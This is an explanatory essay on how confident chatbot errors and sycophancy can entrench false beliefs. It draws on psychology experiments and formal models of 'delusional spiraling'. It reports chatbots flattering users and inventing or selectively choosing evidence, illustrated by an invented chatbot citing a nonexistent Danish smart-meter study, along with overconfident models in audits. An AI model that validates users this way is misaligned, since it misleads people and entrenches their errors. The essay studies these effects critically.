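# Confident AI errors, motivated reasoning and the entrenchment of false beliefs

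## What it means for a false belief to become fixed

Many people now ask chatbots built on large language models whether something is true. Sometimes a chatbot confidently gives a false answer to someone who wants to hear it or already half believes it. That person's suspicion can then become a conviction that later evidence barely changes. A chatbot can show how far to believe it by hedging, giving a percentage, showing its sources or admitting a mistake. Some of these may leave users more open to correction, while others may only make the model wrong less often, and the two effects are easy to confuse.

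An invented conversation shows the pattern. A woman tells a chatbot that she has had headaches ever since the power company put a smart meter in her hall, and asks whether the meter could be the cause. The chatbot replies that it very likely is, and cites a nonexistent 2019 Danish study that supposedly found twice as many headaches among people who sleep within three metres of a smart meter. The next evening, she no longer asks whether the meter is the cause. She writes that the company knew its meters make people ill and installed them anyway.

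The Danish study is a confident falsehood, a false statement that a model makes with no sign of doubt, or with less doubt than its track record warrants. Current models still produce them. In the audit *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's model reported confidence of about 98 out of 100 but was right about 82% of the time. The confidence of Anthropic's model roughly matched its accuracy on clean material and was mildly too high when the evidence was buried. The share of confident errors depends on how disputed answers are scored, but a substantial number remained under every scoring method, and no model ever declined to answer.

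The woman may have reasons to prefer blaming the meter, which an electrician can remove, over a stressful job, which has no such simple fix. Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence to reach the conclusion one wants rather than the most accurate one. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) argued that people cannot believe something just because they want to; they must first construct a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer. She described them searching their own memories for the material. A chatbot can supply it in seconds, including evidence such as the Danish study.

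Confirmation bias is the wider notion. It means seeking, noticing or crediting evidence for what one already believes more than evidence against it, with or without a motive. The woman remembers the headaches she had at home and forgets the ones at the office. *Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998) stresses that people do this even when they have nothing at stake. It describes a puzzle in which participants see the numbers 2-4-6 and have to find the rule. Someone who guesses "successive even numbers" tends to test the guess with more successive even numbers, gets a yes each time, and never learns that the rule was "increasing numbers".

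People mostly want to be true what they already think is true, so it is hard to separate the effects of wanting and believing. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) treats this as one of the field's open problems and describes a recent attempt to solve it. Participants reported whether they thought a policy worked and whether they supported it, then judged the methods of a fictitious study of the policy. Both belief and support contributed to the bias in their judgments.

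The matching fault in the chatbot is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or validate what the user says at the expense of accuracy or balance. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, define pandering on factual claims as expressing support that tracks the user's apparent stance more than any new evidence the user has supplied would warrant. This definition excludes reasonable changes of mind, such as a patient's on hearing a doctor's diagnosis. A score of 20 means that the model's answer moves about a fifth as far as the user's stance. Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani (2024), in *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, found that models yield in this way when users suggest wrong answers, and *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that models trained for warmth do so more. A delusional spiral,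 a pattern familiar from case reports, is a run of exchanges in which such validation keeps raising the user's confidence in a false belief.

A false belief has become fixed, or entrenched, when a person holds it with high certainty, barely revises it when given good evidence against it, and returns to it after being corrected. As early as 1877, C. S. Peirce argued in *The Fixation of Belief* that doubt is an irritation, that inquiry stops once a firm belief relieves it, and that the belief satisfies us whether it is true or false.

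### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

Studies of chatbots and belief measure at least four different things.

A model's error rate is the share of its answers that are false, whoever receives them. Researchers can measure it with a set of questions and an answer key, without human subjects.

Reliance is how often a person adopts the model's answer. It is a behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude, and people sometimes have to rely on a system they do not trust. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, under-reliance is rejecting correct advice, and appropriate reliance is telling correct advice from wrong and acting accordingly. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found that the measures are still fragmented. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two common ones. Switch fraction is how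 often people drop their first answer for the AI's. Weight of advice is how far they shift towards the AI's answer. For example, someone who guesses 40, hears 80 and settles on 60 has given the advice a weight of one half.

Both measures miss the point at which entrenchment begins. The woman with the headaches suspected the meter before she asked, and the chatbot agreed. Her answer already matched the chatbot's, so she had no reason to switch or move closer to it, and a study that counted switches would record no reliance on the false detail.

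Her certainty, though, probably went up. Researchers usually measure this by asking people how sure they are, often on a scale from 0 to 100. Certainty can rise without any gain in accuracy. In *It Matters How You Say It* (2026), participants judged claims before and after reading AI advice in several rhetorical styles, and their confidence rose under every style, including those that did not improve their accuracy. Certainty can also rise without extra thought. Petty, Siev and Briñol (2023), in *Attitude Strength*, describe an experiment in which students read arguments for a new university policy and then took a rigged quiz. Students given an easy quiz came to think they had considered the arguments carefully, and they became more certain and more willing to act, although they had done no more thinking than the others.

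Showing that a belief is entrenched, and not just confidently held, takes two further observations: how far it moves when someone presents good evidence against it, and where it stands some time later. Petty and his co-authors make a similar distinction. They count an attitude as strong if it lasts, resists change and affects what people think and do, and they treat certainty as a separate attribute that usually accompanies strength. It does not always do so. *A new look at the consequences of attitude certainty* (2008) compared one-sided with mixed attitudes in three experiments and concluded that certainty amplifies an attitude's existing effect, which does not always strengthen the attitude. This research concerns attitudes, meaning evaluations of things as good or bad. A belief about what causes headaches is not quite an attitude, so the distinction between certainty and strength can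 be applied to beliefs more safely than any particular effect size.

Some resistance to evidence follows from arithmetic alone. Suppose the woman is 99% sure, then sees evidence that is ten times as likely if the meter is harmless as if it is harmful. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, divides her odds by ten, from 99 to 1 down to 9.9 to 1, which leaves her about 91% sure. A neighbour who started at 50% and saw the same evidence would drop to about 9%. She moved 8 points and he moved 41, but neither reasoned badly. A small shift on a 0-to-100 scale therefore isn't by itself evidence of bias or stubbornness. But anything that makes someone more certain of a false belief will make the next correction look weaker, even if that person is perfectly rational. A rating taken straight after the correction also misses the last part of the definition, because a belief can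 weaken at first and return within weeks.

### Two assistants

An assistant that makes fewer errors can still do more to entrench false beliefs. Suppose 1,000 users each ask one yes-or-no question, and 200 of them already believe the wrong answer while the other 800 believe the right one. Assistant A gives a false answer 10% of the time, at random, so about 20 of its 100 errors confirm a mistaken user's belief and the other 80 go to users who were right. Assistant B gives a false answer only 4% of the time, but always by agreeing with a mistaken user, so all 40 of its errors confirm false beliefs.

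| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| False answers, of 1,000 | 100 | 40 |
| False beliefs confirmed, of 200 | 20 | 40 |
| False answers to users who had it right, of 800 | 80 | 0 |
| Accuracy over all users | 90% | 96% |
| Accuracy with the 200 mistaken users | 90% | 80% |

B makes fewer than half as many errors and confirms twice as many false beliefs. A ranking by error rate would put it first.

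That does not yet make B the worse assistant, because A's other 80 errors go to people who had the right answer and may give them false beliefs. If every user adopted whatever the assistant told them, A would leave 100 people mistaken and B only 40. Which assistant does more lasting damage depends on how many of those beliefs become entrenched. Let *c* be the chance that a confirmed false belief becomes entrenched, and *n* the chance that a false answer given to someone who was right creates a false belief that becomes entrenched. Suppose, for simplicity, that mistaken users who get the right answer give up their belief. A then produces 20*c* + 80*n* entrenched beliefs and B produces 40*c*, so B does more damage if *c* is more than four times *n*. In the simulations in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026),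 falsehoods that agreed with the user caused more spirals than random falsehoods given at the same rate. This favours a large *c*, but only experiments with people can establish its ratio to *n*.

Now let B state its confidence. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy: on the days when a calibrated forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain, it rains 60% of the time. In symbols,

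$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{stated confidence} = v) = v$$

for every value *v* that the forecaster uses. Say B always puts its confidence at 96%. Over all 1,000 users it is right 960 times, so it is perfectly calibrated. With the 200 who are mistaken it is right 160 times, which is 80%, and with the other 800 it is right every time. The overall figure is the weighted average:

$$0.2 \times 80\% + 0.8 \times 100\% = 96\%$$

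Four points of underconfidence across four times as many people cancel out sixteen points of overconfidence with the people who need a warning. A mistaken user who would act on a 90% chance but not on an 80% chance acts when she should have waited. If Assistant A always stated 90% confidence, it would be right 90% of the time in both groups.

Gopalan and Hu (2025) warn of this weakness in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, a survey of the mathematics. Calibration is measured on average over a whole population, so a predictor can be badly miscalibrated for a small group (their example is patients with an unusual medical history) while the overall error hardly changes. They also note that a forecaster who always announces the average is perfectly calibrated. B's 96% is only an average of this kind, so it can't be used to tell which answers are wrong.

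The usual remedy is multicalibration, which *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced. It requires calibration within every subgroup that can be efficiently identified from the available data. B cannot identify the mistaken users this way, because it would need the right answer first. It can identify the cases where its answer agrees with the user's belief, and its calibration looks nearly fine there. B agrees with 840 users, 40 of whom are wrong, so its answer is correct in a little over 95% of these cases. The user, too, can see only whether B agrees. Only someone who has the correct answers and sorts users by their initial beliefs can see the sixteen-point gap.

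Most calibration scores don't involve this kind of sorting. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) rewarded a model for agreeing with planted wrong answers, then tested it on a standard set of exam questions. The model's average gap between confidence and accuracy grew by 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1, well within random variation. This result could mean that the training did little or that the average hid the damage.

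### What each kind of evidence can show

Tests that involve only language models can measure error rates, but they can't show what a real person would go on to believe. If the testers ask each question twice, with the simulated user leaning a different way each time, they can also learn whether the errors change to match the user's leaning, which is the difference between A and B.

Formal models instead simulate a user who revises her beliefs by fixed rules. They can show that a mechanism is sufficient to produce an effect. For example, *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows that a user with no bias and no motive still becomes more confident without getting closer to the truth if the chatbot draws its examples from her own hypothesis and she does not know it. A derivation cannot show how often real conversations meet those conditions.

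Experiments with people can show cause and effect because participants are randomly assigned to chatbots. A study measures reliance if it ends with participants making a choice, and certainty if it ends with them rating how sure they are. To measure entrenchment, researchers have to show participants counterevidence after the conversation and contact them again later to see whether the false belief lasted.

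Conversation logs and case reports cover real use, over weeks instead of minutes, on matters that people care about, but they lack a comparison. A log of the smart-meter conversation would show the woman's claims getting bolder from one evening to the next. A reader could not tell from it whether her claims would have become just as bold with a search engine and a sympathetic neighbour, or how many other people read about the same Danish study and gave it no further thought.

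## Experiments on belief resistance and correction without AI

Researchers who study chatbots and belief have taken most of their designs from older experiments, in which people received evidence on paper or on a web page, without any back-and-forth. Some well-known findings from those experiments have replicated and others have not, which matters when predicting whether chatbots will produce the same effects.

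### Two sides read the same evidence

In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), Lord, Ross and Lepper surveyed 151 Stanford students and selected 48 with firm, consistent views on the death penalty, half in favour and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters crime and one finding that it does not. For each, the student saw the result, then the method and some criticisms of it, and rated from −8 to 8 how well the researchers had conducted the study. The students also reported how much the reading had changed their views.

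Supporters of the death penalty rated the pro-deterrence study 3.1 points higher than the anti-deterrence study, while opponents rated it 1.8 points lower. Psychologists call this biased assimilation, in which people accept agreeable evidence more or less at face value and find fault with disagreeable evidence of the same quality. By the end, supporters reported having moved 1.5 points further in favour and opponents 1.7 points further against. If those reports were accurate, showing both sides of a question to people who disagree would move their views further apart.

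In the appendix to *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash*, Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the experiment online with 118 people and found the same pattern in both the ratings of the studies and the self-reported changes. They still rejected the original conclusion, because everyone in the original experiment had read the same mixture, so there was no comparison group, and because the students had estimated how much their own views had changed. Guess and Coppock therefore randomly assigned 686 people to different pairs of reports (two in favour of deterrence, two against, two inconclusive, or a mixture) and asked everyone the same questions before and after.

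Measured this way, both supporters and opponents of the death penalty moved in the direction of the evidence. People who read two reports in favour of deterrence rated their belief in it about one point higher on a seven-point scale than people who read two against, and the gap was nearly the same among supporters and opponents. The gap in support for the death penalty itself was smaller, at 0.68 points among supporters and, after a small correction in the paper's *Errata*, 0.23 among opponents. Guess and Coppock ran two more experiments, on the minimum wage and on gun control, the latter shortly after the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando. Across all three experiments, 23 of their 24 estimates were in the direction of the evidence. They concede that these averages could hide a few individuals who moved the other way.

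The two measures most likely disagree because people who are asked how an article changed them partly report which side they are on. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) also found polarization on capital punishment in the changes people reported. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, found that real polarization, a shift from a moderate position to a more extreme one, does happen after mixed evidence, but infrequently. So a user's statement that a chatbot strengthened or changed her opinion is much weaker evidence than ratings of her opinion taken before and after the conversation.

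### What remains when the evidence is gone

People can keep a belief even after all the evidence for it is withdrawn. In *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) told participants that they had done well or badly at a novel task, telling real suicide notes from fake ones, and then revealed that the experimenters had fixed the scores in advance. Participants accepted this, but those given good scores still rated their ability at the task higher than those given bad scores did.

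Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, tested whether a belief about the outside world survives when the evidence for it is discredited. Students read about two firefighters, one successful and one not, along with each man's answers to a test of risk-taking. For half the students the successful man was the risk-taker, and for the other half he was the cautious one. The experimenters then told some students that both cases were fictitious, that chance had decided which version each student received, and that nobody running the study knew the true relationship.

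In the second of their two experiments, Anderson and his co-authors also asked some students to write down why the relationship held before telling them the truth. Everyone then predicted how often successful and unsuccessful firefighters would choose the risky option on new test questions. The gap between students who had seen the two opposite versions shows how much of the invented evidence was still at work:

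| What happened to the students | Gap between the two versions, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Never learned that the cases were fictitious | 81 |
| Learned it after writing an explanation | 68 |
| Learned it without writing an explanation | 36 |

Being told the truth removed more than half of the effect among students who had not written an explanation, but only about a sixth among those who had. Although each group had just ten students, writing an explanation also made a clear difference when the experimenters combined their three measures of belief.

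When the experimenters questioned them afterwards, the students could describe accurately what was fictitious, but thought it irrelevant because the relationship seemed true to them anyway. One warned that it would be impossible to convince anybody of the opposite. Anderson and colleagues concede that this can be reasonable, since a made-up case may lead someone to notice a real mechanism. But students given the opposite version found an equally good mechanism for the opposite belief, so at least one group had to be moving away from the truth.

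The woman with the smart meter would be in a similar position if the chatbot admitted that the Danish study it cited did not exist. By then she might have come up with her own explanation of why a meter in the hall would cause headaches, and that explanation would no longer depend on the study. A chatbot can also write the explanation for her, but the firefighter experiment does not show whether reading an explanation preserves a belief as well as writing one does.

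Outside the laboratory, corrections usually arrive as a later line in a story. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* describes a task psychologists use to imitate this. Participants read 10 to 15 short messages about an unfolding event. An early message suggests a cause, such as carelessly stored flammable materials in a warehouse fire, and a later one withdraws it. Participants then answer questions about the event, and the experimenters count how often they still use the withdrawn cause in their reasoning. This continued use is called the continued influence effect.

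People can remember a correction and still rely on the misinformation. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* reports an experiment in which 65% of people who had read a plain correction to the warehouse story acknowledged the correction but still used the withdrawn cause at least once. With a story about a van crash, the figure was 22%. *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010) found that a detailed warning at the outset, which described this effect, reduced it but did not eliminate it.

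Johnson and Seifert, who made the warehouse story well known, found that people kept using discredited information when it explained what had happened, but not when the same content appeared incidentally. A correction that only removes a cause leaves the event unexplained. In *How to unring the bell*, a meta-analysis that statistically pooled many experiments, Walter and Murphy (2018) found that corrections appealing to coherence had larger effects than corrections in general, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.35 respectively. Telling the woman with the headaches "that study does not exist" would probably work better if it were followed by a better explanation of her headaches.

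The warehouse figure is not a settled estimate of how much misinformation's influence usually survives a correction. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020), in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation*, pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a remaining effect of only −0.05 on the correlation scale, barely distinguishable from zero. Most participants in such studies have no reason to care about the events described, such as a fictional warehouse fire.

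### Whether corrections backfire

For about a decade, many journalists and some scholars believed that correcting people's false beliefs on subjects they cared about strengthened those beliefs. The idea came largely from five experiments that Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler ran in 2005 and 2006 and published in 2010. Undergraduates read a mock news article in which a politician made a misleading claim, and some of them read a version that also corrected it. In the best-known case, the correction said that Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction before the American invasion. Among conservatives, 64% of those who read the correction agreed that Iraq had had such weapons, compared with 32% of those who read the article without it.

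Only 33 conservatives took part in that experiment, so the result depended on a few answers. A correction about tax cuts also backfired among conservatives. When Nyhan and Reifler repeated the Iraq experiment a few months later with simpler wording, the correction made conservatives more accurate. Nyhan (2021) points out in *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* that the effect appeared in two of the five experiments and that other people treated it as a general law.

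Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested for the backfire effect on a much larger scale, with corrections on 52 issues and more than 10,100 participants. They chose polarized political subjects, where backfire seemed most likely, and found no correction that produced it. A second version of the idea holds that a correction makes a myth more familiar by repeating it, and that people then mistake familiarity for truth. This version also has little support. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences* traces the only clear demonstration to an unpublished manuscript about a flu vaccine leaflet.

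Some apparent backfire is probably noise. If people's answers to a question vary from day to day, some people will give a higher rating after a correction, whatever it contained. In *Backfire effects after correcting misinformation are strongly associated with reliability*, Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022) found more backfire on items that people answered less consistently across two tests. Likewise, if a single user's rating rises from 70 to 75 after a chatbot disagrees with her, the change may be noise.

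Corrections can fade even when they do not backfire. Nyhan attributes the survival of political myths partly to this decay, and gives the example of the rumour that Barack Obama was born outside the United States. Belief that he was born in the country rose after he published his full birth certificate in April 2011, but by 2012 it had fallen back to its earlier level, a decline that a survey taken in May 2011 would have missed. People kept hearing the rumour from politicians and media on their own side, while the certificate was news only once.

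### A disputed average

The size of the immediate effect is also disputed. In 2023, Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín published a meta-analysis of 205 effects from experiments on misinformation about science, with 60,861 participants. The average effect of correction, which they called the debunking effect, was 0.19 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.43. Because the interval includes zero, several later papers cited the meta-analysis as evidence that corrections of scientific misinformation do not work.

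L. H. Butler and colleagues objected in 2025 that the meta-analysis's average combined two different effects. *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (Chan and Albarracín, 2025) explains how it did so. The correction effect compares people who saw only the false claim with people who also saw a correction. The persistence effect compares corrected people with people who never saw the false claim. The meta-analysis gave the persistence effect a minus sign and averaged it with the correction effect.

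In an invented example, people who have never heard a false claim put its probability at 30%, people who have heard it say 70%, and people who have heard it and then a correction say 50%. The correction effect and the persistence effect are both 20 points. The persistence effect enters the average as −20, so the debunking effect is zero. A zero on this measure therefore means that the correction undid half of the false claim's effect, not that it did nothing.

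The correction effect alone was 0.39, with an interval from 0.28 to 0.50, so Butler's group is right that corrections of scientific claims reduce belief. Chan and Albarracín do not dispute this and say they never claimed otherwise. They respond that only 28% of experiments reported both effects, and that averaging let them use the rest. They also argue that the correction studies show a sign of publication bias. Studies with weak corrections seem to be missing, which would make 0.39 too high.

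Chan and Albarracín also dispute Butler and colleagues' count of 18 out of 52 citing papers that took the result to mean corrections were ineffective, accepting only six. However, their own table marks at least eleven more as making that claim. They set these aside mostly because the papers were citing the debunking effect, but taking that effect to mean corrections are ineffective is the misreading at issue.

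The correction effect measures how far a belief moves, and the persistence effect measures how much of the falsehood remains. Both are useful for studying entrenchment, but their average is not. Neither shows how a long-held belief would respond to correction, since many of these experiments introduce the false claim only minutes before correcting it. Walter and Murphy found a correlation of 0.48 for misinformation that experimenters had made up, but only 0.14 for misinformation already in circulation.

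### Motive or prior belief

Psychologists disagree about why real-world beliefs resist correction more than invented ones do. Kunda argued that people want certain conclusions and search for justifications that would pass as objective. Biased assimilation looks like a clear case of this, as did the backfire effect while it was still accepted.

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking Clearly About Causal Inferences of Politically Motivated Reasoning*, question how to interpret the typical experiment, which gives the same information to people of two parties and finds that each side judges it by whether it suits them. The two sides also held different beliefs beforehand, and even someone with no motive should trust a surprising result less than an expected one. The experimenters randomised the information but could not randomise people's party, so the results could reflect either motive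 or prior belief.

Prior beliefs can lead people to disagree about a study's quality even when neither wants a particular answer. In a simple example, two readers agree that 70% of studies are sound, that sound studies get the right answer 90% of the time, and that unsound ones are right half the time. One reader is 90% sure that the death penalty deters crime, and the other is only 10% sure. Both then read a study that found no deterrence. By Bayes' rule, the first should think it 46% likely that the study is sound, and the second 79%. They disagree sharply about its quality, as the Stanford students did. Yet both move towards its finding, as Guess and Coppock's participants did, with the first reader's belief in deterrence falling from 90% to 72% and the second's from 10% to 3%.

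In *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, Benoît and Dubra (2016) argue that even a population that moves apart after reading the same mixed evidence may be evaluating it without bias, if people hold different background assumptions about what the evidence would look like if the claim were true or false. But this defence rules out very little. If unbiased reasoning can produce convergence, parallel movement and polarization, then observing one of them is not evidence for or against bias.

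Measuring people's beliefs in advance and adjusting for them helps only partly, because belief and desire are correlated and both are hard to measure exactly. A better design holds belief fixed and varies desire. For instance, an experimenter could take people with no view on some question, promise a random half of them a bonus if the answer turns out to be yes, and give everyone the same evidence. Any difference between the halves would have to come from the bonus. However, wanting a few dollars may not resemble wanting to be healthy or to have been right all along.

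The economist Michael Thaler found a way to use motives that people already have. In *The Fake News Effect* (2024), participants first gave a guess about some politically charged number, placed so that they thought the truth equally likely to lie above or below it. They then received a message that the truth was above their guess, or that it was below, from a source that either always told the truth or always lied, and judged which kind of source it was. Someone who thinks "above" and "below" equally likely expects a truthful source to say "above" half the time, and a lying source too:

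$$P(\text{"above"} \mid \text{truthful}) = P(\text{"above"} \mid \text{lying}) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The message therefore carries no information about its source, whatever the participant believed at the start, so someone reasoning only from prior beliefs should trust both messages equally. Thaler's participants put more trust in the messages that favoured their party. Prior belief can't fully explain that difference, although the result doesn't show how much ordinary resistance comes from motive.

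Nyhan reports that paying people for accurate answers usually shrinks the gap between parties. The payment could work by reducing motivated reasoning, but it could also make people think harder, guess differently, or stop giving survey answers just to support their side. On the most prominent disputed facts, it changes answers only modestly.

In a conversation with a chatbot, the two explanations call for different remedies. If the woman with the headaches resists correction because of what she already believes, enough good evidence should eventually change her mind, and she needs an accurate idea of how reliable the chatbot is. If she resists because of what she wants, more evidence gives her more to argue with, and making the alternative easier to accept may help more.

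### What confidence does

High confidence can make people less responsive to contrary evidence even when they have no stake in the answer. In *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias*, Rollwage and colleagues (2020) asked participants which way a cloud of dots was drifting and how sure they were, then showed them more dots before asking for a final answer. When participants had been highly confident in their first answer, their brain activity reflected new evidence that supported it but barely reflected new evidence against it. A strong prior alone would not produce this effect, because someone who starts out 99% sure can change their belief less while still giving contrary evidence its full weight.

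In a memory experiment, Butterfield and Metcalfe (2001) asked people general knowledge questions, had them rate their confidence in each answer, showed them the correct answers and then tested them again. People were more likely to correct errors they had made with high confidence than those made with low confidence. Psychologists call this hypercorrection and usually explain it by surprise, as when someone who was certain that Sydney is the capital of Australia pays attention on hearing that it is Canberra.

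After participants gave their first answer, the dots task showed them ambiguous evidence that they had to weigh for themselves, and a confident person could ignore it. The quiz instead gave them a definite answer, from a source they had no reason to doubt, on a matter they did not mind getting wrong. A chatbot correcting the year of a treaty is in a similar position to the quiz, but hypercorrection gives little reason to expect a user to be easily corrected when a chatbot questions their belief about what causes their headaches.

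Even in the quiz, the correction can wear off. Butler, Fazio and Marsh (2011) tested people immediately and again after a week. Overall, people still corrected high-confidence errors more often than other errors, but when they had forgotten the right answer, high-confidence errors were the ones they were most likely to repeat.

The adviser's confidence also matters. In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility*, Tenney, MacCoun, Spellman and Hastie (2007) had mock jurors judge witnesses who either were confident about everything or admitted being unsure of a minor detail. At first, the jurors found the fully confident witness more credible. When both witnesses turned out to be wrong about that detail, the jurors forgave the one who had been unsure and preferred them to the confident witness, whose error counted against their whole testimony.

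This suggests that overconfident advisers face a market penalty, but only if someone discovers the error. Tenney and a different group of colleagues showed in 2019 that the penalty also depends on how advisers express their confidence. Advisers who had stated their overconfidence in words lost credibility when people learned how they had performed. Those who had conveyed it through manner and tone mostly kept their credibility, perhaps because they had made no definite claim that anyone could hold against them. The chatbot that cited the Danish study conveyed confidence through an assured tone and a precise detail, without giving a percentage. Unless the woman looks for the study, she will not learn that she should trust the chatbot less.

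### Two accounts of conspiracy belief

These disagreements have had the largest practical consequences for conspiracy theories, the textbook case of beliefs that evidence does not change. On the psychological-needs account, which Douglas, Sutton and Cichocka set out in *The Psychology of Conspiracy Theories* (2017), people adopt such theories to satisfy a need to understand events, to feel safe and in control, and to think well of themselves and their group. Counterevidence should then do little, because the needs remain even if the theory is refuted. Most of the support for this account is correlational. For example, people who feel powerless or uncertain tend to believe more of these theories. Douglas and her co-authors note that conspiracy theories may be better at attracting people with these needs than at satisfying them.

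The rival explanation is that believers have rarely seen good evidence against their specific beliefs. A person convinced that the 2001 attacks on New York were an inside job may know dozens of details about the melting point of steel, while the average friend or pamphlet can offer only the claim that the idea is absurd. Nyhan cites some data that fit this explanation. Before the 2016 American election, only 3% of people who read a fact-checked article on an untrustworthy website also read the fact-check, so the rest can't be said to have resisted it.

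Past failures to talk people out of conspiracy theories do not show which account is right. A meta-analysis by Stasielowicz (2024), which Chan and Albarracín quote, found such beliefs about as hard to reduce as false beliefs about science, but with large differences between methods. Both accounts predict that a generic rebuttal will fail, but they make different predictions about a rebuttal that answers the believer's own reasons in detail. Such rebuttals were hard to produce for thousands of people until chatbots could hold debunking dialogues with them.

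In *Overconfidently Conspiratorial*, Pennycook, Binnendyk and Rand (2025) report eight studies with 4,181 American adults. The more conspiracy theories people believed, the more they overestimated how well they had done on tests of numeracy and perception. Believers also overestimated how many others agreed with them. In three of the studies, only 12% of the conspiracy claims had majority support, but believers thought they were in the majority 93% of the time.

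Overconfidence of this kind could explain why believers lack counterevidence, without appealing to their needs. Someone who trusts her own judgement and thinks most people agree with her has little reason to check. But the studies measured overconfidence and belief at the same time, so they can't establish that the overconfidence came first. Years spent among people who share a theory might also produce it.

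## Formal models of the loop between user and chatbot

People usually ask a chatbot a question when they are unsure, which is also when an answer can most easily change their minds. Human speakers signal doubt with pauses, corrections and phrases such as "I think", but a chatbot's answer may contain no such signals. One hypothesis is that when an unsure user receives a confident false answer, it settles her doubt and her curiosity fades, so she is no longer looking for a correction when one arrives a week later.

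*First Impressions Matter* (Rabin and Schrag, 1999) describes an older experiment that fits this idea. About 90 people watched blurred pictures come slowly into focus. Fewer than a quarter of those who began with a very blurred picture identified it, compared with more than half of those who began with a slightly blurred one. Both groups ended with equally sharp pictures, so the early guesses seem to have made it harder for people to use the better evidence that came later.

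The hypothesis, stated only in words, doesn't specify how many answers it takes to make someone certain or how much depends on the user's own bias. Formal models can answer such questions, at least for simulated users.

### A rational user and a validating chatbot

Chandra and colleagues simulate a conversation about a claim that is either true or false, such as whether smart meters cause headaches. The user starts at 50%, and each round has four steps:

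1. The user voices an opinion, which she picks at random in proportion to her belief. If she thinks it 70% likely that the meter is harmful, she voices that suspicion in 70% of such rounds.
2. The chatbot privately draws *k* facts that bear on the claim. In the simulations *k* is 2, and each fact has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth.
3. The chatbot picks one fact to report.
4. The user revises her belief by Bayes' rule.

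The sycophancy rate, π, is the share of replies in which the chatbot reports whatever will most increase the user's belief in the opinion she has just voiced. Its other replies are impartial, meaning that it reports one of its facts at random and truthfully. Chandra and colleagues cite measurements that put π between 50% and 70% for leading models. The simulated chatbot only validates the user's latest message and is not designed to persuade her of anything in particular, so any lasting change in her belief is a by-product.

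The basic sycophant can invent a fact if neither of its true facts suits the user. A factual sycophant reports only true facts, but chooses the one that suits the user best. A naive user assumes that the chatbot is always impartial. An informed user knows that it may be sycophantic but not how often. She starts by treating every value of this frequency, π, as equally likely, then updates her estimates of both π and whether the claim is true with each reply.

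Chandra and colleagues varied π in steps of 0.1 and ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds each at every value. They counted how many users became at least 99% sure of the falsehood at any point. The baseline is a chatbot with π = 0.

| | Chatbot can invent facts | Chatbot reports only true facts |
|---|---|---|
| Naive user | Rises with π, from almost none to half of conversations at π = 1 | Lower, but rises with π and exceeds the baseline from π = 0.1 |
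| Informed user | Much lower; exceeds the baseline from π = 0.1 to 0.5 and declines from about 0.6 | Lower than for naive users, but rises with π and exceeds the baseline from π = 0.2 |

The figure is one half because a chatbot that always invents support provides no information about the world, so naive users become convinced of whichever opinion they happened to voice first.

With the chatbot that invents information, informed users are at greatest risk when it is moderately sycophantic. An informed user soon notices if the chatbot nearly always agrees with her, and she stops learning from it. If it is sycophantic less often, its replies deserve some trust, so she also trusts some of the slanted ones.

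Informed users were also misled more often by the factual sycophant than by the inventing one. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selecting facts is harder to detect than inventing them, and a simple calculation supports this. If the user keeps voicing the false claim and the chatbot always tries to validate it, an inventing chatbot agrees every time. A factual one agrees only 64% of the time, because sometimes both of its facts favour the truth, and its occasional disagreement makes it look honest. Experiments would be needed to show whether selective truth works as well on people.

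### The arithmetic of a spiral

The sums that follow use the paper's parameters but do not appear in it. A fact is 1.5 times as likely (60% against 40%) if the claim it favours is true, so each one multiplies or divides the naive user's odds by 1.5. Going from 50% to 99% means going from odds of 1 to odds of 99:

$$1.5^{\,n} \ge 99 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 99}{\ln 1.5} \approx 11.3$$

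She therefore has to hear 12 more facts for the falsehood than against it. With an impartial chatbot, 40% of the facts favour the falsehood, and the chance that she ever hears 12 more for it than against it is (0.4/0.6)¹², or less than 1%.

A factual sycophant with two facts to choose from can find a true one that favours the falsehood unless both favour the truth, so it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.6² = 64%. If the user voices the truth instead, she hears a fact favouring the falsehood only when both facts do, which happens 16% of the time. Let *p* be her current belief in the falsehood. If the chatbot always validates, the chance that its next fact favours the falsehood is

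$$0.64\,p + 0.16\,(1-p) = 0.16 + 0.48\,p$$

This exceeds one half when *p* is above about 71%, and the average reply then moves her away from the truth instead of towards it. Three more facts on one side than the other are enough to take her from 50% to 77%, so a few unlucky replies at the start can determine what she ends up believing.

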